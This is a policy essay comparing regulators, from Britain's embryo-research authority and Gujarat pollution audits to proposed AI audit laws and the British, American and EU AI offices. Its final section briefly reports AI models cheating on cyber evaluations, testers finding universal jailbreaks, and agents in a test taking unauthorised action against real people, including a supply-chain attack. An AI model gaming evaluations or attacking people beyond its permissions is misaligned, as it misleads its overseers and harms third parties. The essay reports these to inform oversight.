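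Parliament took six years to act. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early vote but ran out of time. Medical organisations then set up a voluntary licensing scheme, which let them show MPs what controlled research looked like. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 made it a crime to do embryo research without a licence. It also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses research projects and fertility clinics.

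The HFEA's chair cannot be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Eight of the 12 members at its May 2026 meeting were lay people, according to HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026). Its licensing committee considers how many eggs and embryos a project needs, and had recently postponed two decisions so that it could ask for more information. Scientists at the HFEA have to persuade people who gain nothing from the research, whereas at Asilomar most of the people judging the danger belonged to the profession that wanted to do the work.

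### How mitochondrial donation became legal

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in it can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In the technique used at Newcastle, doctors fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. They then remove the nuclear DNA from the donor's egg and replace it with the parents' nuclear DNA. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents and a tiny fraction, in the mitochondria, from the donor. A daughter could pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, so a mistake could last for generations.

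The 1990 Act did not allow mitochondrial donation. In 2008 Parliament amended the Act to let ministers permit it through regulations, which both houses would have to approve. An expert panel convened by the HFEA reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014, and each time asked for specific experiments that researchers had not yet done. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, examined the ethics, and the HFEA consulted the public. In February 2015 the House of Commons approved the regulations by 382 votes to 128, and the Lords then approved them too.

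Clinics could not start immediately after legalisation. A fourth scientific review recommended cautious use in 2016, and the HFEA licensed the clinic in Newcastle in 2017. The HFEA still has to approve each patient separately, and it approved only three applications in 2025–26, according to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026).

The Newcastle team published its results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in July 2025. Of 22 women who had begun the treatment, seven had given birth to eight children, all healthy at birth, and another was pregnant. Between 0 and 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA in the children's blood was faulty, whereas disease usually appears at much higher levels, often around 80 per cent. The results are encouraging, but eight children is a very small sample and the oldest was only about two. The share of faulty DNA may also rise in some tissues as the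 children grow.

In the United States, by contrast, Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration in December 2015 from considering applications to alter embryos in ways that children could inherit. An American-led team had already avoided American regulators by transferring an embryo to a patient in Mexico. The baby was born in 2016, but the parents declined further routine testing of his mitochondria, so doctors have learned little from the case. Britain's slower approach produced a small series of patients whom doctors intend to follow for years.

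### Should the 14-day limit move?

For most of its history, the 14-day limit did not restrict research in practice, because embryos did not survive that long in a laboratory. That began to change in 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, and according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*, culture beyond two weeks is now feasible. The limit's long survival is therefore weaker evidence of scientific restraint than it seems.

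In 2024 the HFEA recommended extending the 14-day limit on embryo research to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and genetic conditions. Organs begin to form in the third and fourth weeks, and researchers have few other ways to study this period, though they can sometimes obtain older tissue from terminated pregnancies. Some opponents reject all embryo research. Peter Thompson, the HFEA's chief executive, acknowledged in a speech that others accept the present law but think scientists should first do more with the 14 days they have. Critics can also reasonably worry that the limit will do little to restrain research if it is extended as soon as scientists reach it.

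The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the 14-day rule since early 2025. It brought together more than 100 people from across the country for a citizens' summit, which Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Citizens' Summit to explore public views on future of the '14-day rule'* (2026) announced in February. The council planned to publish its final report in the autumn. The summit included the public far better than Asilomar did. Other countries are changing related rules but keeping the 14-day limit. In November 2026 the Dutch senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). Dutch researchers could previously use only embryos left over from IVF, which were already too old to show what happens just after fertilisation.

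### A regulator that cannot update its own law

The HFEA can approve a new project within months, but only Parliament can change the Act, and it has made major changes only once, in 2008. In *Modernising fertility law* (2023), the HFEA complains that it cannot fine clinics. It must also inspect every clinic at least every two years, however good its record, which leaves less time for the bad ones. It wants discretion over inspections and a wider range of penalties.

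The HFEA also wants Parliament to be able to approve major scientific developments through regulations, without reopening the whole Act (*Fertility law needs modernising, says UK regulator*). This would extend the method that worked for mitochondrial donation. But MPs can only accept or reject regulations, not amend them, and the 2015 Commons debate lasted just 90 minutes. Years of review beforehand made up for this, and a wider power should require similar review.

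Science has already outpaced the Act in places. Researchers can now grow stem cells into structures that mimic early embryos without using an egg or sperm. In a June 2026 briefing, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that British scientists rely on a voluntary code for this work. It warns against treating these structures as embryos, because a similar legal interpretation effectively stopped the research in Australia. The Council says the law should distinguish them from embryos and ban implanting them.

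The government has been slow to respond. According to HFEA (2026), the health department's chief scientific adviser accepted that a 35-year-old Act needed reform, but ministers left reform out of their legislative programme in May 2026. This is a mild form of the pacing problem. The regulator noticed the gap and proposed changes years ago, but Parliament and the ministries have delayed them.

### How rare planned adaptation is

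In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) tried to find out how often American agencies update old rules as knowledge improves. A programme counted as planned adaptation only if it had both a prior commitment to a review and new evidence for that review.

McCray and colleagues began with a 1996 summary of nearly 40 agencies' reports on reviewing their rules, which yielded 11 candidate programmes. Lawyers and officials suggested 12 more, and nine government-wide initiatives brought the total to 32. More than half failed the first check because the researchers could not confirm that the programme had happened or had changed anything of substance. Six of these were promises to review rules every few years that nobody seemed to have kept. Other agencies changed rules without studying their effects, or studied the effects without changing the rules. The road safety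 agency, for example, published a series of evaluations, but its staff did not know of any rule that had changed as a result.

The five remaining programmes covered air pollution, aircraft safety, medicines already on sale, nutrition standards for people, and nutrition standards for animals. The air pollution programme was the best developed. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency to review its standards every five years and paid for research on fine particles to inform the reviews. The agency had at first measured all airborne particles together. As studies linked smaller particles more strongly to illness, it moved to those under 10 micrometres and then to those under 2.5. The agency often missed its deadlines, and sometimes began a review only after a court ordered it to.

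In all five cases, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who decided whether to change the rule. When McCray and colleagues could trace a programme's origin, they usually found that outsiders such as Congress had imposed it. Agencies had good reason to resist, because they had little money for reopening old decisions and a rule that might soon change is harder to enforce. Companies and campaigners often preferred stability too.

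The survey was informal and may have missed cases. The recombinant DNA guidelines are not on its list but seem to qualify, because the NIH promised annual reviews and its scientists ran experiments to test the danger. They only partly fit the pattern, though, because scientists themselves had asked for the reviews and many of the people who judged the evidence also advised on the rules. Britain's handling of mitochondrial donation fits better, because an expert panel assessed the science and Parliament made the decision.

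### What made adaptation possible

Both regulators had time. Seventeen years passed between the 2008 amendment and the Newcastle results, and nobody could have sold the treatment to millions of people in the meantime. The pause on recombinant DNA research lasted only about seven months before Asilomar, but relatively few laboratories could do that research, and most of them depended on public grants.

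The work was also fairly visible. Embryo researchers need eggs and embryos from clinics that the HFEA already licenses, so it would be hard to run a large secret project in Britain. Such work can go unnoticed elsewhere. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. A court in China jailed him the following year, too late to prevent the experiment.

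Researchers could also test the main fear about recombinant DNA on a small scale, with mice in a secure laboratory. The NIH could therefore relax its rules based on test results instead of waiting for years without an accident.

Money probably also mattered. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says that the new techniques had no practical application yet. Genentech, the first major company to use them, was founded only in 1976, so few investors stood to lose from a pause. Fertility treatment has since become a much bigger business. The number of IVF patients in Britain rose from about 6,000 in 1991 to nearly 52,000 in 2021, and most clinics are now private. Many sell "add-ons", extra treatments that often lack good evidence. The HFEA can refuse a research project that would use too many embryos, but it can only rate add-ons and recommend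 that clinics discuss the risks with patients. Parliament never gave it stronger powers over add-ons, and clinics now have a financial reason to oppose such powers.

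## Overseers paid by the firms they oversee

British fertility clinics fund most of the HFEA's work through fees, and drug companies fund much of the FDA's the same way. But a clinic that dislikes the HFEA cannot switch to another regulator. In many other industries, firms both pay their inspectors and choose them. The best evidence of how this affects inspections comes from factories in western India.

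### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 the high court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to hire outside auditors. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution control board. To keep auditors from going easy on the plants that paid them, the scheme required them to renew their certificates every two years and barred them from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The board could also disqualify any auditor who filed a false report.

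These protections did not work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some of the measurements.

In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the board's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, so the plant had no control over the money. Engineers from technical colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the researchers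 also tied the fee to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old system, where auditors did not expect them to. The auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for airborne particles from boilers, with 73 per cent in a narrow band just below it. The engineers found that 59 per cent were over the limit.

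Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was obeying the law. The new system cut this to about 5 per cent.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, with average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which shrinks by a third to nearly a half when Duflo and colleagues cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

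The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because of how the board punished violations. When a plant exceeded the limit by less than half, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power in under 10 per cent of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70 per cent. Honest audits seem to have changed a plant's behaviour only when the owner expected the board to act on them.

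### Which parts of the reform mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, the common pool and the repeat measurements. But several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

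The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. Nobody randomised the timing of the bonus, so something else that changed that year could explain the rise. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system soon after engineers had re-checked one of their clients there, presumably because they realised somebody might check again.

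Higher pay for auditors, checks on their readings and random assignment to plants probably depend on each other. If auditors earn more but nobody checks them, they can take the extra money and still invent readings, much as a higher salary doesn't deter bribery when nobody is caught. If engineers check the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins auditors business. Random assignment doesn't help much if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

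The extra cost was about $1,300 a plant, and Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. In 2015 the board made random assignment its normal practice, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* reports that the board also adopted a fixed fee. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period plants or auditors might learn to bribe the engineers too.

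### Credit ratings

The same arrangement failed on a much larger scale in finance. A company or bank that issues a bond normally chooses and pays the agency that rates the bond's risk, although investors paid for ratings until about 1970. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled thousands of home loans at a time into securities, which they could sell easily only with a top rating. A bank that found one agency too strict could try another.

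The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported to Congress in 2011 that Moody's had given its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the securities it had given that rating in 2006. Some of these ratings were honest mistakes, because the agencies' models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once.

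But there is also evidence that the fees mattered. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Only a few agencies dominate the market, and each has a valuable reputation to protect, but concern for reputation was evidently not enough to keep fees from influencing ratings.

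In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a reform similar to Gujarat's. Under Al Franken's proposal, a public board would have assigned the first agency to rate each of these complex securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to study the idea. The SEC published its study in 2012 but never set up the board.

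### The Office of Thrift Supervision

American banks can choose their regulator, within limits, by changing the type of charter they operate under. From 1989 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw federal savings institutions, known as thrifts, which specialised in home loans. Nearly all its money came from fees on these institutions, and the biggest paid the most. If a thrift switched to another charter, the OTS lost that thrift's fees. The OTS gained fees in March 2007, when Countrywide, one of the country's largest mortgage lenders, moved its bank to OTS supervision.

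Washington Mutual, the largest thrift the OTS supervised, provided up to 15 per cent of the agency's income. Senate investigators found that OTS examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies there between 2004 and 2008, but the agency mostly accepted the bank's promises to fix them. Washington Mutual collapsed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history. Earlier that year an OTS official had let another thrift, IndyMac, backdate $18 million of new capital so that its accounts would look healthier. IndyMac failed two months later. Congress abolished the OTS, which closed in 2011.

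Examiners had found the problems at Washington Mutual, so incompetence does not explain the failure. Fear of losing fees is a plausible explanation, but the OTS would have been in trouble even without it. Thrifts had to keep most of their assets in home loans and similar lending, so a housing crash was bound to hurt them more than other banks.

A fairer test would compare two regulators at the same bank, as *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013; journal version 2014) does. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered American banks on a fixed schedule, so a bank cannot arrange to have the easier examiner in a bad year.

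According to *Inconsistent Regulators*, federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. State examiners partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and other assets when a federal examiner was in charge. The federal examiners' strictness seems justified, because banks whose state examiners were relatively lenient were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

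Agarwal and colleagues attribute the gap between state and federal supervisors to the state regulators' greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, and they count the revolving door as a form of corruption. Their study is strong evidence that a regulator's circumstances affect its judgements. State agencies also depend heavily on fees from the banks they charter, whereas the federal supervisors don't charge these banks for examinations, but the study is not good evidence that fees cause the gap.

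Marcelo Rezende, an economist at the Federal Reserve, came closer to isolating the effect of competition for fees. He found in 2014 that regulators gave better ratings to banks that had just switched to them than to similar banks they already supervised.

### FINRA and the stockbrokers

Stockbrokers have less choice. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation, a private body that an industry funds to write and enforce its rules. Two older bodies merged to form it in 2007. It oversees about 3,200 firms and more than 600,000 brokers, and can fine a broker or expel a firm. The firms that fund FINRA can't threaten to leave, because almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join. The SEC has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

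FINRA's bylaws require public governors to outnumber industry governors on its board. Small member firms elect three of the industry governors, large firms three and medium-sized firms one, which prevents the biggest companies from taking all seven of these seats. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a broker, but may have worked in finance earlier and may share the industry's outlook.

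FINRA's record is mixed. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a record of misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of those who did found another job in the industry within a year. Advisers with a record were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. FINRA could have barred more of them. But the study was possible only because FINRA runs a public database of complaints and penalties, which customers can also search.

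Brokers can ask arbitrators to erase a complaint from that database. Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct. The arbitrators were therefore removing information that customers needed. FINRA made erasure harder in 2023.

FINRA also missed Allen Stanford's fraud of about $7 billion, one of the largest of the period. Its own review in 2009 found that at least five sources had given its staff credible warnings about him. Staff held back partly because they thought the certificates of deposit he sold might be outside FINRA's powers. The SEC, a public agency without industry funding, did no better. It had suspected Stanford since 1997 but took more than a decade to stop him.

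FINRA's legal position has become less certain. In 2023 it began an expedited case to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Utah. Alpine argued that a private body cannot exercise such power. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

That same month the Supreme Court let a private company keep helping to run a telephone subsidy, because a federal agency made the final decisions. Together the rulings suggest that a private regulator is fairly safe from legal challenge if a public agency can review its most severe penalties before they take effect, though this review makes it slower to remove a dangerous firm. Alpine also argues that if FINRA's officials exercise government power, the president must control their appointment and removal. This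 argument would do more damage. If courts accept it, FINRA and any AI regulator that copies it will be much more exposed to political interference.

### Why reactor operators watch each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has even fewer formal powers than FINRA. American power companies created it in December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, and fund it and lend it staff. About every two years, a team that includes experienced people from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches operators at work and grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the grades, and it cannot fine a company or shut a reactor.

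In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explained why companies obeyed it anyway. After Three Mile Island, every operator could see that a serious accident at one plant might turn the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) against all of them. A well-run company could lose its reactors because of a badly run one, so it had a strong reason to find the worst plants and make them improve.

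Since 1975 the law has also required every reactor owner to help pay for an accident at any American plant if the damages exceed that plant's insurance. An owner would now owe more than $150 million for each of its reactors.

INPO used this shared danger to put personal pressure on the companies' chief executives. At an annual meeting, its president told them how each plant had done, so anyone responsible for a bad one had to sit among colleagues whose businesses he was endangering. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants, adds financial pressure by requiring INPO membership and considering INPO's grades when it sets premiums.

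Rees also describes a case where peer pressure was too weak. INPO had complained for years about the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. Little changed until March 1987, when the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then told the owner's board that its recovery plans were inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Companies had more reason to listen to INPO because the NRC could close their plants.

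American reactors became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules during the same period, so not all of the improvement can be credited to INPO. Both organizations also missed a serious danger at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel.

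This success would be hard to repeat in most industries. In the 1980s American power companies mostly had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted an equivalent for offshore oil, independent of the industry's lobbyists. The American Petroleum Institute, the main oil lobby, instead set up a safety centre within its own organisation.

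AI companies are partly in the same position as the reactor owners, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers and engineers, and a smaller accident at one company might send its customers to another. A law that made every large developer help pay the damages from any developer's disaster would give them more reason to watch each other.

### Private regulators for AI

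*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that governments decide what outcomes they want from AI regulation, such as a maximum accident rate. A government would license several private regulators and require each AI company to buy the services of one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcomes, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed.

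The proposal would help with speed and competence. A private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature, and could offer salaries close to those at AI companies. But companies would choose their regulator, as banks could choose the OTS, and would probably prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, where officials can count crashes. It is much less reliable for a catastrophe that might happen once in 50 years, because a careless regulator could keep a perfect record for decades.

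Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han modelled such a market in 2023. They warn against paying private regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour. AI companies would adapt to how closely their regulator looked, so a regulator that invested in better tests would find fewer violations and earn less. They recommend paying regulators by default and withholding payment when they miss something they should have caught. This rule is sensible, but it requires someone to discover what the regulator missed, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

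Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed a related plan in 2025 in which AI companies could choose to join a licensed private body. Those that joined and met its standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The government could revoke the licence of a body it found negligent, and every company under that body would then lose the protection.

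That threat is an improvement on credit ratings, because companies would have a reason to avoid a body with a poor reputation. But a lenient certificate could still be worth billions of dollars to companies, because it would protect them from lawsuits. People harmed by a certified model would also find it harder to get compensation from its developer.

### Audit laws in California and Illinois

California's SB 813 was at first much like Ball's plan. Early versions would have made a certificate from a private body a defence in court, or at least made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. By July 2026, the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write standards for AI audits. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, sponsored it, and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's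 *SB 813* (2026).

The law that passed in September includes neither the commission nor the protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how it will designate "independent verification organizations" and when it will suspend them. No AI company has to use one. If a company does and somebody later sues it, a court can consider the audit but doesn't have to accept it as proof of care.

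A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors will be able to sell audits of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor and refer the case to the attorney general. The committee's analysis of an earlier version noted that the bill did not require audits or prescribe how to do them.

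Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires each large developer to retain an independent auditor every year to check its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and covers frontier-model developers with annual revenue above $500 million (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Apart from the audit requirement, the law closely resembles those of California and New York (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors.

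| | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who re-checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | A common pool | Engineers, for a fifth of the readings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No routine check apparent; the attorney general enforces the law |
| California SB 813 | The company, if it wants an assessment | The company may pay, but not according to the result | No routine check required; a state agency can suspend the verifier |
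| California AB 1405 | No rule apparent, so probably the company | No rule apparent, so probably the company | No routine check apparent; a state agency can investigate misconduct |

All three laws leave the company in much the same position as a factory in Gujarat before the experiment. SB 813's ban on tying pay to results is useful, but it does not stop a company from hiring a different overseer the next year. Registration and the threat of removal resemble the protections that had already failed in Gujarat, where the board rarely knew which reports were false.

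AB 1405's revolving-door rule also became weaker. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit. Patent examiners favoured firms they hoped to join, so an auditor who can apply the day after finishing has a reason to be lenient. The 12-month ban would have made leniency less likely.

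Another problem is that Illinois's penalties are small. The state caps fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one, Latham & Watkins reports. Those are 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and the largest developers take in many times more. Factories in Gujarat cleaned up when they could lose their electricity over a bad report. An honest audit may change an AI company's behaviour less if the worst result is a fine it can easily afford. The audit could still influence customers, insurers and other governments if they learn what it found.

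The auditor may also have little to measure the company against. *IL SB0315* (LegiScan, 2026) requires large developers to write their own frameworks for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer whose framework commits it to little could pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework.

### Checking the auditors of AI

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes Anthropic's own proposal, published in June 2026. Developers would still hire their own evaluators, but an evaluator could not have a financial interest in the company and would see its unredacted risk report and most capable models. The evaluator would then publish a review of the report, including any disagreements, and could also publish concerns about the company's conduct during the review. Publication would let other experts spot a careless evaluator, though they could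 not detect a false result without access to the model. Anthropic has a stake in the details because it would be choosing its own evaluator.

Company accounting offers evidence that re-checking auditors' work can help even when firms still choose their auditors. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect samples of auditors' work. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not agree. Phillip Lamoreaux later compared foreign auditors whom the board could inspect with others whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors it could inspect were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls.

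Re-checking audits will be harder for AI than for smoke. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a large gap between their readings usually meant someone had cheated. But two honest evaluators can reach different conclusions about an AI model because one wrote better prompts or gave it better software tools. A bonus for matching the re-check could encourage auditors to use familiar tests instead of inventing better ones.

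Random assignment is difficult because few organisations can test frontier models, and each needs time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in complicated fields, which would suit AI. A state could also let a company reject one auditor from a short list without letting it choose freely.

As a smaller first step, California's state agency could write criteria that require verifiers to keep enough detail for somebody else to repeat their tests, and then pay a second team to repeat a random sample. SB 813 already tells the agency to consider poor documentation as a reason for suspending a verifier. The agency would need the companies' permission to use their models, because the law gives it no power to demand access.

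## The British, American and European AI offices

Public bodies with their own testers do not have to rely on auditors whom AI companies choose and pay. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, tests frontier models, often before their release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside the US Commerce Department. The European Commission's AI Office enforces the European Union's AI Act and is the only one of the three that can punish a company.

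Broadly, each office has some of the three qualities and lacks others: the British office is expert but depends on the companies' goodwill, the American office is expert but vulnerable to politicians' decisions, and the European office is powerful but slow and short of engineers. The three offices also share an important weakness.

### Budgets and powers

Press figures for the British and American budgets disagree mainly because they cover different periods. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports funding of £66 million per financial year. A Bloomberg column in Mint repeats that figure and adds that the government gave AISI £240 million in 2025. The larger sum must cover several years, since it would last more than three and a half years at £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard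 against AI risks*. How much this adds to the annual budget depends on how many years it covers.

The same column lists CAISI's funding as $10 million a year, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million for 2026. Transformer counts $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. The column seems to leave out the loan. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) puts CAISI's total funding since 2024 at $30 million, which roughly matches three years at $10 million. Mahmood also says that CAISI has no regular annual appropriation. This seems to conflict with the $10 million Transformer counts from Congress, unless he means that no law commits Congress to fund the office every year. His paper comes from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied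 with President Trump that wants CAISI to have more money.

At recent exchange rates, AISI's budget is therefore about six times CAISI's if the loan is included and about nine times if it is not. The table uses official figures and legal texts where they exist, and figures from Mahmood and Transformer for CAISI's staff and funding.

| | AISI (Britain) | CAISI (United States) | AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
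| Budget | £66 million a year, before the extra £120 million | About $15 million in 2026 | No separate budget; the Commission funds it |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | 20 to 30 full-time staff in all | About 140 planned in 2024, including lawyers and policy officials |
| Technical pay | About £65,000 to £145,000 | Usually up to $195,200 | Roughly €50,000 to €75,000 on entry for contract staff, before allowances |
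| Legal powers | None over companies | None over companies | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and fine |
| Access before release | Voluntary | Voluntary | No general right to test before release |
| Publication | Publishes many results, but staff sign non-disclosure agreements | Administration reportedly stopped assessments in June 2026 | Must list the riskiest models and protect trade secrets |
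| Protection of leaders | Civil service employment rules, but no fixed term in law | No fixed term in law | Strong job protection for permanent officials, but the Commission can move them |

Money affects the quality of the tests as well as their number. An AI agent can attempt a task many times or work on it for longer, but both use more computing power. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models could do more tasks, and harder ones, when it raised the usual limits on computing power. A poorly funded tester could therefore underestimate how dangerous a model is. AISI also has priority access to public computers worth over £1.5 billion, which is not counted in its annual budget.

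### Britain's testers and the access they depend on

*Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), written by AISI's director at the time, says that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025. Part of the work is attacking the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, a biological weapon. Testers report the weaknesses they find to the company so that it can fix them. Tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request.

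The companies' documents support AISI's account. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. The documents are weaker evidence that CAISI failed, because it may have reported some findings privately.

AISI has also changed its tests as models have changed, which is the main thing a dynamic institution should do. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. If a model can find a shortcut to a high score, the score is a less reliable measure of its ability, so testers have to read what the model did. AISI has since released software that helps them follow an agent's work.

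AISI had a serious accident of its own during a routine cyber test, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the accident, tightened its security, and in October published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The accident damages AISI's claim to competence, because keeping a model contained is a basic part of testing it. But AISI published its mistake within months, whereas Boeing and the FAA left MCAS out of their advice to pilots even after the first crash.

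AISI has unusually strong influence inside government for a body with no powers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In November 2026 its directors wrote directly to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to the Straits Times (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*), the letter said AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though the directors were highly uncertain. The letter also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and said he wanted the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI in 2027.

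Ministers have been slower to turn this influence into law. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister, Clark, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). In September 2026 the chair of the Commons science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and gave AISI a significant role in shaping technical standards (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

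AISI could easily lose access to new models. That same autumn, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give it any until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of American organisations could use it. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

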